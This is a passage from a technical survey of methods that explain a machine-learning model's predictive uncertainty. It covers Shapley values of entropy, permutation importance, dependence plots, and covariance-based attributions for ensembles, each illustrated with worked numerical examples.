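The features carry a lot of information about this patient, because they raise the probability from 10% to 50%. But they also make the diagnosis less certain, so scores for information and uncertainty are not interchangeable.

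Applying ordinary SHAP to a model's entropy gives the third quantity. Watson and colleagues use it in all their experiments because they want to explain entropy rather than information. It is also the easiest to compute, because computing it only requires averaging the entropy of a model that receives all its features. The other two require the probability of each outcome given only some of the features, for every set of features, and an exact calculation would require a separate model for each set.

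For the first two quantities, Watson and colleagues prove that a feature adds nothing to a set of known features in every case if and only if the outcome is independent of the feature given that set. The theorem concerns a feature's contribution to one particular set. They acknowledge that the link to conditional independence is less clear for a Shapley value, which averages over many sets.

The theorem does not cover the third quantity, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model's only feature is a medical test that is positive for half of all patients. The probability of disease is 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. The entropy is 1 bit before the test and 0.47 bits after either result, so the test reduces it by 0.53 bits. But because the entropy is the same after both results, it equals the average, and the test's score under the third quantity is 0. That score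 is correct if the question is why one patient's prediction is less certain than another's, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude from it that the test is useless.

Watson and colleagues also bound each feature's Shapley value at a chosen error rate. They fit the model on half of the data, compute Shapley values on the other half, and take a low and a high quantile of each feature's values as the bounds. If the second half has 999 cases and the error rate is 10%, the bounds are the 50th and 950th smallest values. A new case's value falls between them with a probability of at least 90%, provided the case comes from the same population.

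Narrow bounds around zero suggest that a feature matters little, but they don't prove it. If 3% of patients take a drug that makes their predictions very uncertain, all their high scores can lie above the 950th score. The guarantee applies to the scores, so it doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate is good. It is also of little use for images, where a given pixel means something different in each picture.

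Watson and colleagues applied their Shapley values to a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For one review, the network's uncertainty appeared to come from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". For handwritten digits, the upper loop of a 9 lowered the epistemic uncertainty, while the odd angle of an 8 raised it. These explanations are plausible, but that doesn't guarantee they are faithful to the model.

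The scores still depend on the choice of replacement values for unknown features, as in any use of SHAP. Watson and colleagues compared several ways of drawing these values in a simulation with four features. None was best throughout, but when the features were correlated, the methods that accounted for the correlation tended to come closer to the true Shapley values. Watson and colleagues also reduce computation by sampling the sets of features. With 40 features, the smallest and largest sets carry half of the total weight in a Shapley value but make up only about 0.1% of all sets, which is still more than half a billion.

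### When the explanation comes from a second model

An ordinary regression model has no entropy to explain, so Watson and colleagues use a second model in the regression version of their method, which they call InfoSHAP in their code. They fit the first model to the outcome and record its errors, then train the second to predict the logarithm of the squared error from the same features. Finally, they compute Shapley values for the second model.

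The scores add up on the log scale, so each one multiplies the expected size of the squared error. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 doubles it and a score of −0.69 halves it. The target is very noisy, so the second model needs many cases to find a pattern. If the noise is Gaussian, the logarithm of a single squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.2, which corresponds to a factor of 9. If the first model overfits, errors measured on its own training data will also be too small.

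Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, try to identify which features are making a deployed model less reliable before the true outcomes are known. They measure uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of the training data and records how much its predictions vary. They then train a second model to predict this uncertainty from the features, and explain that model's predictions with TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree-based models.

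In one test, a neural network learned to predict house prices from living area, basement area and a column of random numbers. All three features were then shifted by five standard deviations. Standard tests for changes in data flagged all three, but the Shapley values highlighted only the two areas. The second model fitted the network's uncertainty well, with an R² of 0.94 on held-out cases.

The bootstrap works with any model that a team can retrain many times. Mougan and Nielsen use it to build full prediction intervals, but they use a single estimate of noise and systematic error for the whole dataset, so only the variation between refitted models differs from case to case. If prices are noisier for large houses, neither the intervals nor their explanation can show it. They also train the second model on data five standard deviations away from the original, so its scores may not apply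 to ordinary cases.

Whether explaining the second model explains the first depends on what the second model does. In InfoSHAP, the second model is the uncertainty estimate. Its Shapley values can be perfectly faithful to that estimate, but they show where the first model's errors tend to be large, not how the first model works internally. That may be enough for a user deciding which predictions to check, but not for a developer trying to find the fault in the first model, because a large error can come from noise or from a poor fit.

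In Mougan and Nielsen's method, the first model and its refitted copies already provide an uncertainty estimate, and the second model only imitates it. The explanation can therefore be wrong where the imitation is poor, even if the second model has a high R². Suppose the estimate is 4a + b, where a and b are independent features with the same variance. A second model that outputs 4a and ignores b has an R² of 16/17, or about 0.94. It explains most cases well, but if b is the reason one case is unusually uncertain, its explanation still gives b a score of zero.

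Correlated features cause a similar problem even when the second model matches the original estimate perfectly on the available data. If living area and number of rooms rise together, the second model might rely on the number of rooms even though the original estimate depends on area. Users can test for this by changing one feature and recomputing the original estimate. They can also apply SHAP directly to the bootstrap estimate, without the second model. This is slower because every altered input has to go through all the refitted copies, but for a small table the extra time is often acceptable.

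### Explaining the width of a prediction interval

Some models produce an interval directly, without a second model. *Quantifying and Explaining Machine Learning Uncertainty in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2023) uses a quantile regression forest to predict how long production steps such as pressing and plasma welding will take. An ordinary random forest sends a new case down many decision trees and averages the training outcomes at the ends. A quantile forest keeps the whole distribution of these outcomes, and the range from its 5th to its 95th percentile is a 90% prediction interval. The paper then applies SHAP to the width of that interval.

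In one pressing job, the width of the metal sheet narrowed the interval by 70 minutes and a bend radius widened it by 47. The bend radius had the larger effect on the predicted duration, raising it by 31 minutes, while the sheet width lowered it by 16. A planner who saw only the explanation of the prediction would underrate the sheet width, which did the most to reduce the uncertainty.

Mehdiyev and colleagues also explain each end of the interval separately. This shows how a feature moves each end, which a single score for the width does not. Shapley values are additive, so a feature's score for the width equals its score for the upper end minus its score for the lower end. The bend radius raised the upper end by 68 minutes and widened the interval by 47, so it must have raised the lower end by about 21. This made the job both longer and less predictable. The sheet width narrowed the interval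 by lowering the upper end and raising the lower one.

Long jobs naturally have wide intervals. Intervals averaged 145 minutes for plasma welding and only 33 minutes for a short edging step. Relative to the predicted duration, however, the edging step was more uncertain, with a ratio of 1.73 against 1.38. Mehdiyev and colleagues use this relative width to sort predictions into low, medium and high uncertainty, but they apply SHAP to the absolute width. The two most important features were production quantity and the step's usual processing time, so the SHAP scores may partly explain duration rather than uncertainty. Applying SHAP to the relative width would be just as easy.

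The intervals also have to contain the actual durations as often as intended. Overall they contained 89.5%, very close to the intended 90%. But for one pressing step, the intervals in the low-uncertainty group contained only 72.4%, so explaining why one of those intervals is narrow would mean explaining the model's overconfidence.

This approach needs a model that outputs quantiles, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. But a forest does not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because a case far outside the training data still ends up in some branch of each tree and gets an interval based on the training cases there.

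### Looking for changes that narrow the interval

In *Ensured*, Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024) look for changes to an input that would make the model more certain, as CLUE does, but without using gradients or a generative model. They define uncertainty as the width of an interval around a predicted probability. They set aside some labelled cases for calibration, which means adjusting the model's scores to match observed frequencies. They then add the new case to this set, once labelled "no" and once labelled "yes", and recalibrate each time. The two resulting probabilities for the new case are the ends of the interval.

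Suppose 10 calibration cases have about the same score as the new case, and 6 of them are positive. In the simplest form of the calculation, adding the new case with a negative label gives 6/11 and adding it with a positive label gives 7/11, so the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.64. With 100 such cases, 60 of them positive, the interval runs only from 0.59 to 0.60, because one extra label changes the proportion less.

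Löfström and colleagues treat this width as epistemic uncertainty, but the width captures only part of what that term usually covers. The calibration step uses only the model's score for each case, so two patients with the same score get the same interval, even if one resembles thousands of training cases and the other resembles none. A feature can therefore affect the uncertainty only by changing the score.

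To explain a prediction, the method changes one feature at a time and recomputes the interval. It tries every alternative value for a categorical feature, and values above and below the current one for a numerical feature. It can also combine changes to several features. A change that narrows the interval is an "ensured" explanation. On a wine-quality dataset with 500 calibration cases, single changes gave an average of 15 alternatives per wine, of which 6 reduced the uncertainty. Including combinations raised these numbers to 39 and 17.

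A user needs some way to choose among so many. Löfström and colleagues rank the alternatives by

rank = (1 − w)(1 − U) + wP

where U is the width of the interval, P is the probability of the predicted class, and w is a weight from 0 to 1 that the user sets. A negative weight instead favours changes that make the predicted class less likely. They recommend w = 0.5. Suppose one alternative has U = 0.05 and P = 0.70, and another has U = 0.15 and P = 0.85. With w = 0 the first wins, by 0.95 to 0.85. With w = 0.5 the second wins, by 0.85 to 0.825, although it is the less certain of the two. This happened in one of their own examples about Californian house prices, where the top-ranked changes slightly increased the uncertainty. A user who mainly wants certainty should set w close to 0.

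For one wine, the most useful change was lowering its chlorides from 0.06 to below 0.04, which raised the probability and narrowed the interval. Löfström and colleagues present this as a way to make the prediction more certain. But a wine with fewer chlorides is a different wine, so the change does not reduce the model's uncertainty about the original. More labelled wines with similar scores would narrow the original's interval. Changing one feature at a time can also produce combinations that no real wine has, the problem that CLUE's generative model addresses.

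The method works with any classifier that outputs a score, but it adapts less easily to regression. In the calibration that Löfström and colleagues describe, the interval is the prediction plus a fixed set of past errors, so its width is the same for every input and there are no differences in width to explain. They avoid this by choosing a threshold, such as a house price, and predicting the probability that the outcome falls below it. The width then varies between cases, but the explanation depends on the threshold, and a house priced clearly below one threshold may be close to another.

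## Permutation importance and dependence plots for uncertainty

Some of the oldest explanation tools are simpler than SHAP. They change one column of a table, run the model again and compare the outputs. Wood (2023), in *Model-agnostic variable importance for predictive uncertainty*, adapts three of them to uncertainty: permutation importance, partial dependence plots and individual conditional expectation plots. They work with any model that outputs a probability distribution and don't require gradients, a generative model or further training.

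### Shuffling one feature

Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 to find out which features a random forest relies on. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of test cases and record the quantity of interest for each case.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each case receives another case's value, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered cases.
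4. Average the change in the recorded quantity. This average is the feature's score.

Breiman recorded the model's accuracy. Wood records either the entropy of the prediction or the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If x̃ᵢ is case i after the shuffle and q is the model's predicted distribution, the two scores are

entropy score = (1/n) Σᵢ [ H(q(y | x̃ᵢ)) − H(q(y | xᵢ)) ]

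log-loss score = (1/n) Σᵢ [ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log q(yᵢ | x̃ᵢ) ]

Wood calls the two scores Entropy-PFI and Likelihood-PFI. A team can compute the entropy score on new data before the true outcomes are known. The log-loss score requires those outcomes, but it detects changes that accuracy does not. If shuffling lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6, the predicted class stays the same, but the log loss rises from 0.15 to 0.74 bits.

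For a regression model with a Gaussian output, entropy depends only on the predicted standard deviation, and doubling the standard deviation adds 1 bit. The entropy score is therefore the average change in the base-2 logarithm of the standard deviation. If the model predicts the same standard deviation for every case, every entropy score is zero and the log-loss score reduces to ordinary permutation importance for squared error.

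The procedure takes little computation. Shuffling each of ten features 20 times in a table of 1,250 cases requires 250,000 predictions. Because each shuffle is random, *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, recommends repeating it to get a stable score. Other quantities can replace entropy. In *Integrating permutation feature importance with conformal prediction for robust Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2025) use the width of prediction intervals and how often those intervals contain the outcome.

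### How the changes can cancel

In a hypothetical example, two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. When x₂ is 0, a binary label equals x₁ with probability 0.95. When x₂ is 1, the label is a coin flip. The model predicts these probabilities exactly, so the entropy of its predictions depends only on x₂. The entropy is 0.29 bits when x₂ is 0 and 1 bit when x₂ is 1, with an average of 0.64 bits.

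Shuffling x₂ changes its value in half of the cases. Entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit in a quarter of all cases and falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits in another quarter. The average entropy stays at 0.64 bits, so the entropy score of x₂ is zero, although individual entropies change by 0.36 bits on average.

The log loss rises in both groups. Cases that go from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 1 lose a confident and usually correct prediction, so their average loss rises from 0.29 to 1 bit. For cases that go from x₂ = 1 to x₂ = 0, the model now gives 95% probability to a label that is wrong half the time, so their average loss rises from 1 to 2.20 bits. Averaged over all cases, the loss rises by 0.48 bits.

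| Effect of shuffling | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in entropy (entropy score) | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of the change in entropy, ignoring its sign | 0 | 0.36 bits |
| Average rise in log loss (log-loss score) | 0.96 bits | 0.48 bits |

The log-loss score does not identify the source of the uncertainty either. It is twice as high for x₁ as for x₂, because x₁ determines which label is more likely. Only the unsigned change in entropy singles out x₂ as the source.

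Wood proves that this cancellation occurs for any feature that is independent of all the others, so such a feature has an entropy score of zero. Shuffling it produces another sample from the same population, which has the same average entropy. The Shapley values for Z in Watson and colleagues' example averaged to zero for a similar reason. In a finite test set the score will not be exactly zero, but it gets closer as the set grows.

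### What the two scores show together

A high entropy score means that the model is more certain with the feature's true values than with shuffled ones, not that the feature makes the model uncertain. Wood interprets the score as a measure of how strongly a feature's true value supports the conclusion that the other features suggest.

A simulated classification task shows this behaviour. Wood generated ten independent features and made the label depend on the sum of the first four, with 10% label noise. In a random forest trained on 3,750 cases, those four features had similarly high log-loss scores. Wood then replaced feature 10 with a copy of feature 1 and trained a new forest. The log-loss score of feature 1 fell, because the forest could now get the same information from the copy. But features 1 and 10 had the highest entropy scores, because shuffling either one gave them conflicting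 values. Copying an irrelevant feature raised the entropy scores only slightly.

The result was similar in regression with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training data. Four of the five features were correlated in pairs, and they had lower log-loss scores and higher entropy scores than the fifth, which was independent. Wood also varied the noise in the outcome and found that both scores rose as the noise fell. Entropy scores rose because entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, so adding 0.1 to a variance of 0.5 raises the entropy by 0.13 bits, while adding it to a variance of 2 raises it by only 0.04.

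Wood therefore recommends reading the two scores together. If both are zero, the model probably doesn't use the feature. A positive log-loss score with an entropy score near zero suggests the feature carries information the others lack. If both are positive, the feature shares some of its information with the others, and the log-loss score probably understates how useful it is.

Wood trained a Gaussian process and a neural network on real data to predict the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. For both models, age had the highest log-loss score but a small entropy score, which on this reading suggested that age was unrelated to the ingredients. A separate random forest supported this. It could not reliably predict age from the ingredients alone, but did much better when also given the strength.

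That extra check is needed because a zero entropy score does not prove independence. For example, if a regression model's log-variance is x₁ + x₂ and the two features are strongly correlated, shuffling x₂ leaves the average of x₁ + x₂ unchanged. Both entropy scores are then zero, even though the features share information and together determine all of the uncertainty. A feature's score can be nonzero only if the feature is related to the others and its effect on the entropy depends on their values.

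The score can also be negative, although Wood expects it to be positive in general because shuffling moves cases into sparse regions where a good model is less certain. For example, two yes-or-no features might each be "yes" half the time and agree in 90% of cases. If the label is a coin flip when they agree and certain when they disagree, an exact model has an average entropy of 0.9 bits. Shuffling either feature makes them agree only half the time, which lowers the average to 0.5 bits. The entropy score is then −0.4 bits, even though every combination already occurs in the data.

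*Uncertainty-Aware Feature Importance in Deep-Drawing Using Entropy-PFI on Production Data* (2026) reports a larger application, to more than 46,000 cycles of a metal-forming process. It used a Gaussian process with 19 input features and added noise and correlation to test the scores. The paper concludes that the entropy score represents contributions to uncertainty more faithfully than SHAP or ordinary permutation importance. However, an entropy score should respond to added correlation, because correlation is part of what it measures. A harder test would use a sensor that is independent of the others but whose readings determine how noisy the outcome is, because its true entropy score is zero.

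### Plotting uncertainty against a feature's value

Because increases and decreases in entropy can cancel in an average, Wood also plots the entropy at each value of a feature. To make this partial dependence plot, Wood sets the feature to the same value in every test case, averages the model's entropy, and repeats this for a range of values. In the illustration, the plot for x₂ rises from 0.29 bits at 0 to 1 bit at 1, while the plot for x₁ is flat at 0.64. The plots therefore show the effect of x₂, which the entropy score missed. For concrete, the entropy also varied with age, even though age had a small entropy score.

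Wood applied the plots to a random forest and a Bayesian neural network trained on a standard diabetes dataset. Blood glucose had the highest log-loss score in both. The entropy was fairly low at low glucose levels and peaked at about 150. One explanation is that patients with and without diabetes were both common between 100 and 170 in the training data, so a reading in that range does little to distinguish them. The plot is more useful to a doctor than a single importance score because it shows which readings leave the model unsure.

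A partial dependence plot averages over cases, so it can still hide opposite effects. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which instead draw a separate curve for each case, showing how the model's output for that case changes as one feature varies. In the diabetes data, the entropy curves of patients with diabetes were generally higher at low body mass, possibly because the training data had no diabetic patients with such low values. The average curve did not show this. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* also proposed centred curves, which all start from the same point, making opposite directions easier to see.

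Individual curves can also reveal when a plot depends on unrealistic inputs. Wood trained a Gaussian process on points generated around the border of a square, with none in the middle. The partial dependence plot showed high entropy at middle values of each feature. The ICE curves showed that this happened only when the other feature also had a middle value, a combination absent from the data. The average curve peaked above the entropy of any real test case. Marking each case's actual value on its curve, as Wood does, helps users see which parts describe real data.

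Wood suggests that the curves can help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If they all rise in some range, noisy outcomes may be the cause. If they rise only for cases whose real values lie elsewhere, the model is probably extrapolating. The first half of this rule fails for the square, where all the curves rose near the outer edge even though the noise was the same everywhere. The rise must have come from having fewer training points nearby.

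Plots of log loss need more caution because the altered cases keep their old labels, which came from a different feature value. Wood takes a high value to mean that the model predicts less accurately and confidently in that range. In the illustration, the average loss is 1.24 bits when x₂ is set to 0 in every case and 1 bit when it is set to 1, which wrongly suggests that predictions are worse at x₂ = 0. For real cases, the loss is only 0.29 bits at x₂ = 0, compared with 1 bit at x₂ = 1. A user who wants to know where the model predicts badly should group the real cases by x₂ and average the loss in each group.

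ICE plots can also partly explain a single case, which permutation importance cannot. For a patient with an uncertain prediction, the glucose curve shows how the entropy would change if glucose alone were different. But a model with 30 features has 30 such curves for every patient, each varying only one feature, and the curves do not divide the entropy among the features as Shapley values do.

### Correlated features

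Permutation importance and dependence plots can both create unrealistic cases when features are correlated. To study the effect on ordinary permutation importance, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features, five with the same weight. When the features were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked those five about equally. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked that pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. Linear regression kept the correct order because it extrapolated correctly.

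In Wood's tests, correlated features had lower log-loss importance scores because they shared information. Hooker and Mentch found that extrapolation can instead inflate a correlated feature's importance. A user cannot tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

Wood argues that extrapolation is less of a problem for the entropy score, which is meant to measure how much less certain the model becomes about unfamiliar combinations. This works only if the model does become less certain, which a forest does not reliably do. Hooker and Mentch explain that different trees may match an impossible combination to different groups of real cases. The entropy rises only when those groups have different labels.

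The usual remedy is to restrict the shuffle so that each new value fits the rest of the case. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. If a house has five rooms where its floor area suggests four, the error is +1. Exchanging it for another house's error of −1 gives three rooms, which is plausible for that area. They first transform every feature to follow a normal distribution, which keeps the new values within the observed range. They prove that the altered data follow the same distribution as the original data if the dependence between the features has a Gaussian form.

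This remedy does not work for the entropy score. Wood proves that the score is then zero for every feature, because the shuffled data have the same distribution as the original data and therefore the same average entropy. Restricted shuffling also requires a model of how the features are related, so it is not strictly general-purpose. *xplainfi* lists several options for this model, including one based on random forests that handles tables with both numbers and categories but takes more computation.

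Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing the feature and retraining the model. In the illustration, the best model without x₂ has an average entropy of 0.85 bits, 0.21 bits more than the full model's. But removing x₁ raises the entropy by 0.36 bits, even though x₁ has no effect on the full model's entropy. Retraining therefore measures how informative a feature is, not whether it explains the original model's uncertainty. It also requires an extra training run for each feature.

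*Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences* (Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari, 2019) avoids cancellation by using a divergence, which is never negative, to measure how far the whole predicted distribution moves when one feature changes slightly. In a simulation with only ten observations, a feature with no real effect on the outcome received a positive score because the predictions became less certain further from the data. However, the score also responds to changes in the predicted mean, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the feature affects uncertainty. The method requires a formula for the predicted distribution and its derivatives, which many models do not provide.

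A simpler remedy is to keep the shuffle but average the squared change in entropy, so that increases and decreases cannot cancel. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect predictor under squared error, ordinary permutation importance equals the average squared change in the prediction. They do not apply the result to entropy, but the calculation is the same. In the illustration, shuffling x₂ gives an average squared change of 0.25. Half of that, about 0.13, equals the variance of the entropy across all cases, so x₂ accounts for all the variation and x₁ for none.

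This unsigned score needs only the predictions that the entropy score already uses, not the true outcomes. It can also be nonzero under a restricted shuffle. It does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the uncertainty, but a partial dependence plot or ICE curves often can. Wood's experiments do not include such a score, so it still needs to be tested on real models.

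## Why uncertainty depends on features acting together

Changing one feature at a time can miss uncertainty that depends on a combination of features. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) shows that combinations matter whenever uncertainty is measured as the variance of the predictions of an ensemble's members. It proposes a method for dividing this variance among single features and pairs of features.

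### Squares and products in the variance

If an ensemble has M members and member m predicts yₘ, the variance is s² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average prediction. Multiplying out the squares gives a weighted sum of products of predictions:

s² = Σₘ Σₘ′ bₘₘ′ yₘ yₘ′

The weight bₘₘ′ is 1/M − 1/M² when m and m′ are the same member, and −1/M² otherwise. With two members, the weights are 1/4 and −1/4.

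Suppose each member is a linear model without a constant term, so that its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The product of two such predictions contains only squares, such as x₁², and products of two features, such as x₁x₂. Bley and colleagues call these terms second-order effects and conclude that they dominate predictive uncertainty.

The variance is exactly second-order only when the ensemble members are linear and have no constants. If two members predict x + 1 and −x − 1, their variance is (x + 1)², or x² + 2x + 1, which includes the first-order term 2x. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and each piece usually has its own constant, so how far second-order effects dominate has to be checked for each network.

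### Taking the covariance of the explanations

The method starts with an ordinary attribution of each member's prediction. Let Rᵢₘ be the score of feature i for member m. Bley and colleagues attribute the product of two predictions to pairs of features by multiplying the scores: the pair (i, j) receives Rᵢₘ × Rⱼₘ′. They adapted this rule from earlier work on explaining similarity between inputs. Putting it into the weighted sum above gives

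Rᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ (Rᵢₘ − R̄ᵢ)(Rⱼₘ − R̄ⱼ)

where R̄ᵢ is the average score of feature i across the members. This is the covariance of the two features' scores. In practice, a user explains every member's prediction with the same attribution method and computes the covariance matrix of the results.

Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the variance of one feature's scores. The off-diagonal entry for two features is positive if members that give one a high score also tend to give the other a high score, and negative if they tend to give the other a low score.

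The entries add up to the ensemble's variance if each member's scores add up to its prediction. Summing over i and j gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ [ Σᵢ (Rᵢₘ − R̄ᵢ) ]² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)² = s²

The middle step holds because the scores of member m sum to yₘ and the average scores sum to ȳ. A feature that no member uses also receives no credit in the matrix, provided the attribution method scores it zero for each member.

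### Two ensembles at the same input

Two small ensembles show why the off-diagonal entries matter. Each has two linear members, and the input is (1, 2). A feature's score is its weight times its value.

In the first ensemble, the members have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They predict 3 and −3, so the variance is 9. Their scores are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which gives the covariance matrix

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
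|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 4 |

The diagonal accounts for only 5 of the 9 units of variance. The other 4 arise because the two features push each member's prediction in the same direction, so the disagreements reinforce each other.

In the second ensemble, the weights are (2, −1) and (−2, 1). Both members predict 0, so the variance is 0. Their scores are (2, −2) and (−2, 2):

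| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Feature 2 | −4 | 4 |

The members make the same prediction at this input because their disagreements about the two features cancel, yet the diagonal still totals 8. The disagreements would not cancel at (1, 1), where the members predict 1 and −1. The diagonal therefore reflects a real disagreement between the members, but it does not explain any uncertainty in this prediction.

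Diagonal scores can thus omit shared uncertainty or include uncertainty that cancels. They can also be identical for predictions with very different variances. An ensemble whose members have weights (−1, 1) and (1, −1) has the same diagonal scores as the first ensemble, 1 and 4, but its predictive variance is 1 instead of 9.

### Sharing the interactions between features

The full matrix is often too large to read. For an image of 784 pixels, it has more than 600,000 entries, so users usually want one score per feature. Bley and colleagues suggest either keeping only the diagonal or splitting each interaction equally between its two features. With the equal split, each feature's score is the sum of its row in the matrix. In the first ensemble, the scores are 3 and 6, which add up to the variance of 9.

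The equal split is also a Shapley value. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proved that when the variance of a portfolio's total return is divided among its assets, each asset's Shapley value is the covariance of its return with the total. The same formula applies when each feature's scores across the ensemble replace an asset's returns. In the first ensemble, the variance is 1 with only feature 1's scores, 4 with only feature 2's and 9 with both. Feature 1 adds 1 if it is included first and 5 if it is included second, an average of 3. Feature 2 adds 4 or 8, an average of 6.

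Ordinary SHAP applied to the ensemble's variance usually gives different numbers, because it measures departures from the average variance. The table below compares the three sets of scores at the input (1, 2). The SHAP scores assume independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Members' weights | Variance | Diagonal | Equal split | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 9 | 1, 4 | 3, 6 | 2, 5 |
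| (2, −1) and (−2, 1) | 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1 | 1, 4 | −1, 2 | −2, 1 |

In the second row, the average variance over the data is 5, so SHAP correctly shows that this combination of values makes the prediction more certain than usual. The equal split gives two zeros. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that it always does so when the total variance is zero, however large the individual variances are. A user who saw only the zeros would not learn that the members disagree strongly about both features.

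In the third row, feature 1 reduces the uncertainty, since setting it to 0 would raise the variance from 1 to 4. The equal split and SHAP both give it a negative score, as they would an asset that hedges a portfolio's risk. A diagonal score cannot be negative, because it is a variance.

For these linear ensembles, applying integrated gradients directly to the variance, with a baseline of (0, 0), gives exactly the same equal-split scores as the covariance method. This simpler approach loses only the breakdown of each score into the feature's own effect and the effect of its interactions. In nonlinear networks, the two approaches can give different scores.

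*InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that Shapley values divide every interaction evenly among the features involved. This can hide important information, as *Shapley Sets* (2023) shows with the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent and average zero. Each feature scores 1, although a small change in x₂ or x₃ affects the output twice as much as the same change in x₁. The paper proposes giving x₂ and x₃ a joint score instead. With a joint score for uncertainty, the user would know to examine the two measurements together.

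The share of the variance attributed to interactions depends on how pairs of features are scored. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) describes another way to score them, which applies an attribution method twice. Applying integrated gradients twice to the first ensemble's variance, again from (0, 0), gives diagonal entries of 2 and 5 and off-diagonal entries of 1. The rows still add up to 3 and 6, but the diagonal now holds 7 of the 9 units instead of 5. The covariance matrix has the advantage of matching the terms of the variance (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁², x₂² and 2x₁x₂ equal 1, 4 and 4.

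The size of an interaction also depends on whether uncertainty is measured by variance or standard deviation. In the first ensemble, the standard deviation is 1 with feature 1's scores alone, 2 with feature 2's alone and 3 with both. Each feature adds the same amount whether it is added first or second, so there is no interaction to divide between them. In the second ensemble, the standard deviation is 2 with either feature alone and 0 with both, so the interaction remains.

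The standard deviation is easier to interpret than the variance, but harder to divide among features. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) reports no known closed formula for its Shapley values. Merging some features can also change the scores of the rest. In an example from Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, three independent contributions have variances of 1, 4 and 9. The first has a Shapley value of 0.45 for the standard deviation, but this rises to 0.57 if the other two are merged. Merging does not change the other features' Shapley values for the variance, so a user can add up the scores of all the pixels in a region.

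Despite these limits, the diagonal scored better than the equal split in Bley and colleagues' feature-flipping tests, possibly because interactions are informative only close to the original input.

### Two meanings of the same variance

Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, prove that the variance of a feature's Shapley values across random models generally differs from the Shapley value of the variance. In the first ensemble, for example, the features' Shapley values have variances of 1 and 4, while the Shapley values of the variance are 3 and 6. They work with Gaussian processes, for which they can calculate the covariance matrix of the explanations from a formula, without training separate ensemble members.

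They use this matrix to measure how uncertain the explanation is, whereas Bley and colleagues use theirs to explain why the model is uncertain. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives an example from energy-efficiency data in which two features have similar average importance, but one has a much more variable score. The paper advises users to adjust their trust in the explanation to reflect this variability. Under Bley and colleagues' interpretation, the feature with the more variable score would be a larger source of uncertainty in the prediction.

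Both interpretations can be correct, because ensemble members with different predictions often have different explanations too. But the interpretations differ for the second ensemble, where the explanation is very uncertain and the prediction is not uncertain at all. The explanation is uncertain because feature 1 scores 2 for one member and −2 for the other.

### CovGI, CovLRP and the condition on the scores

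Bley and colleagues name each version of the method after the attribution technique it uses. CovGI uses gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the prediction with respect to that feature. For piecewise-linear members, each entry of the CovGI matrix equals half the second derivative of the variance with respect to two features, multiplied by both features' values. In the first ensemble, every second derivative is 2, so the entries are the products of the feature values: 1, 2, 2 and 4.

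CovLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation, with a setting γ that gives positive contributions extra weight to make the explanation more stable. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3 and −1 from two inputs and passes back a relevance of 2. With γ = 0, the inputs get scores of 3 and −1. With γ = 0.2, the positive contribution counts as 3.6, and the scores become about 2.77 and −0.77. They still add up to 2, but both are smaller in magnitude.

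Bley and colleagues place no specific restriction on the attribution technique, while Schiller and colleagues require, among other things, that its scores add up to the prediction.

Constants can break this condition even with gradient × input or LRP. The members x + 1 and −x − 1 predict 2 and −2 at x = 1, so their variance is 4. The gradient × input scores for x are 1 and −1, which have a variance of only 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same scores, because it leaves out the members' disagreement at the baseline. In LRP, some of the relevance goes to the constants in the network and never reaches the input features.

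A simple remedy is to treat whatever the scores leave out as one more feature. In this example, the leftover is 1 for the first member and −1 for the second. The matrix then has four entries of 1, totaling 4. Users who don't do this should at least compare the matrix's total with the ensemble's variance.

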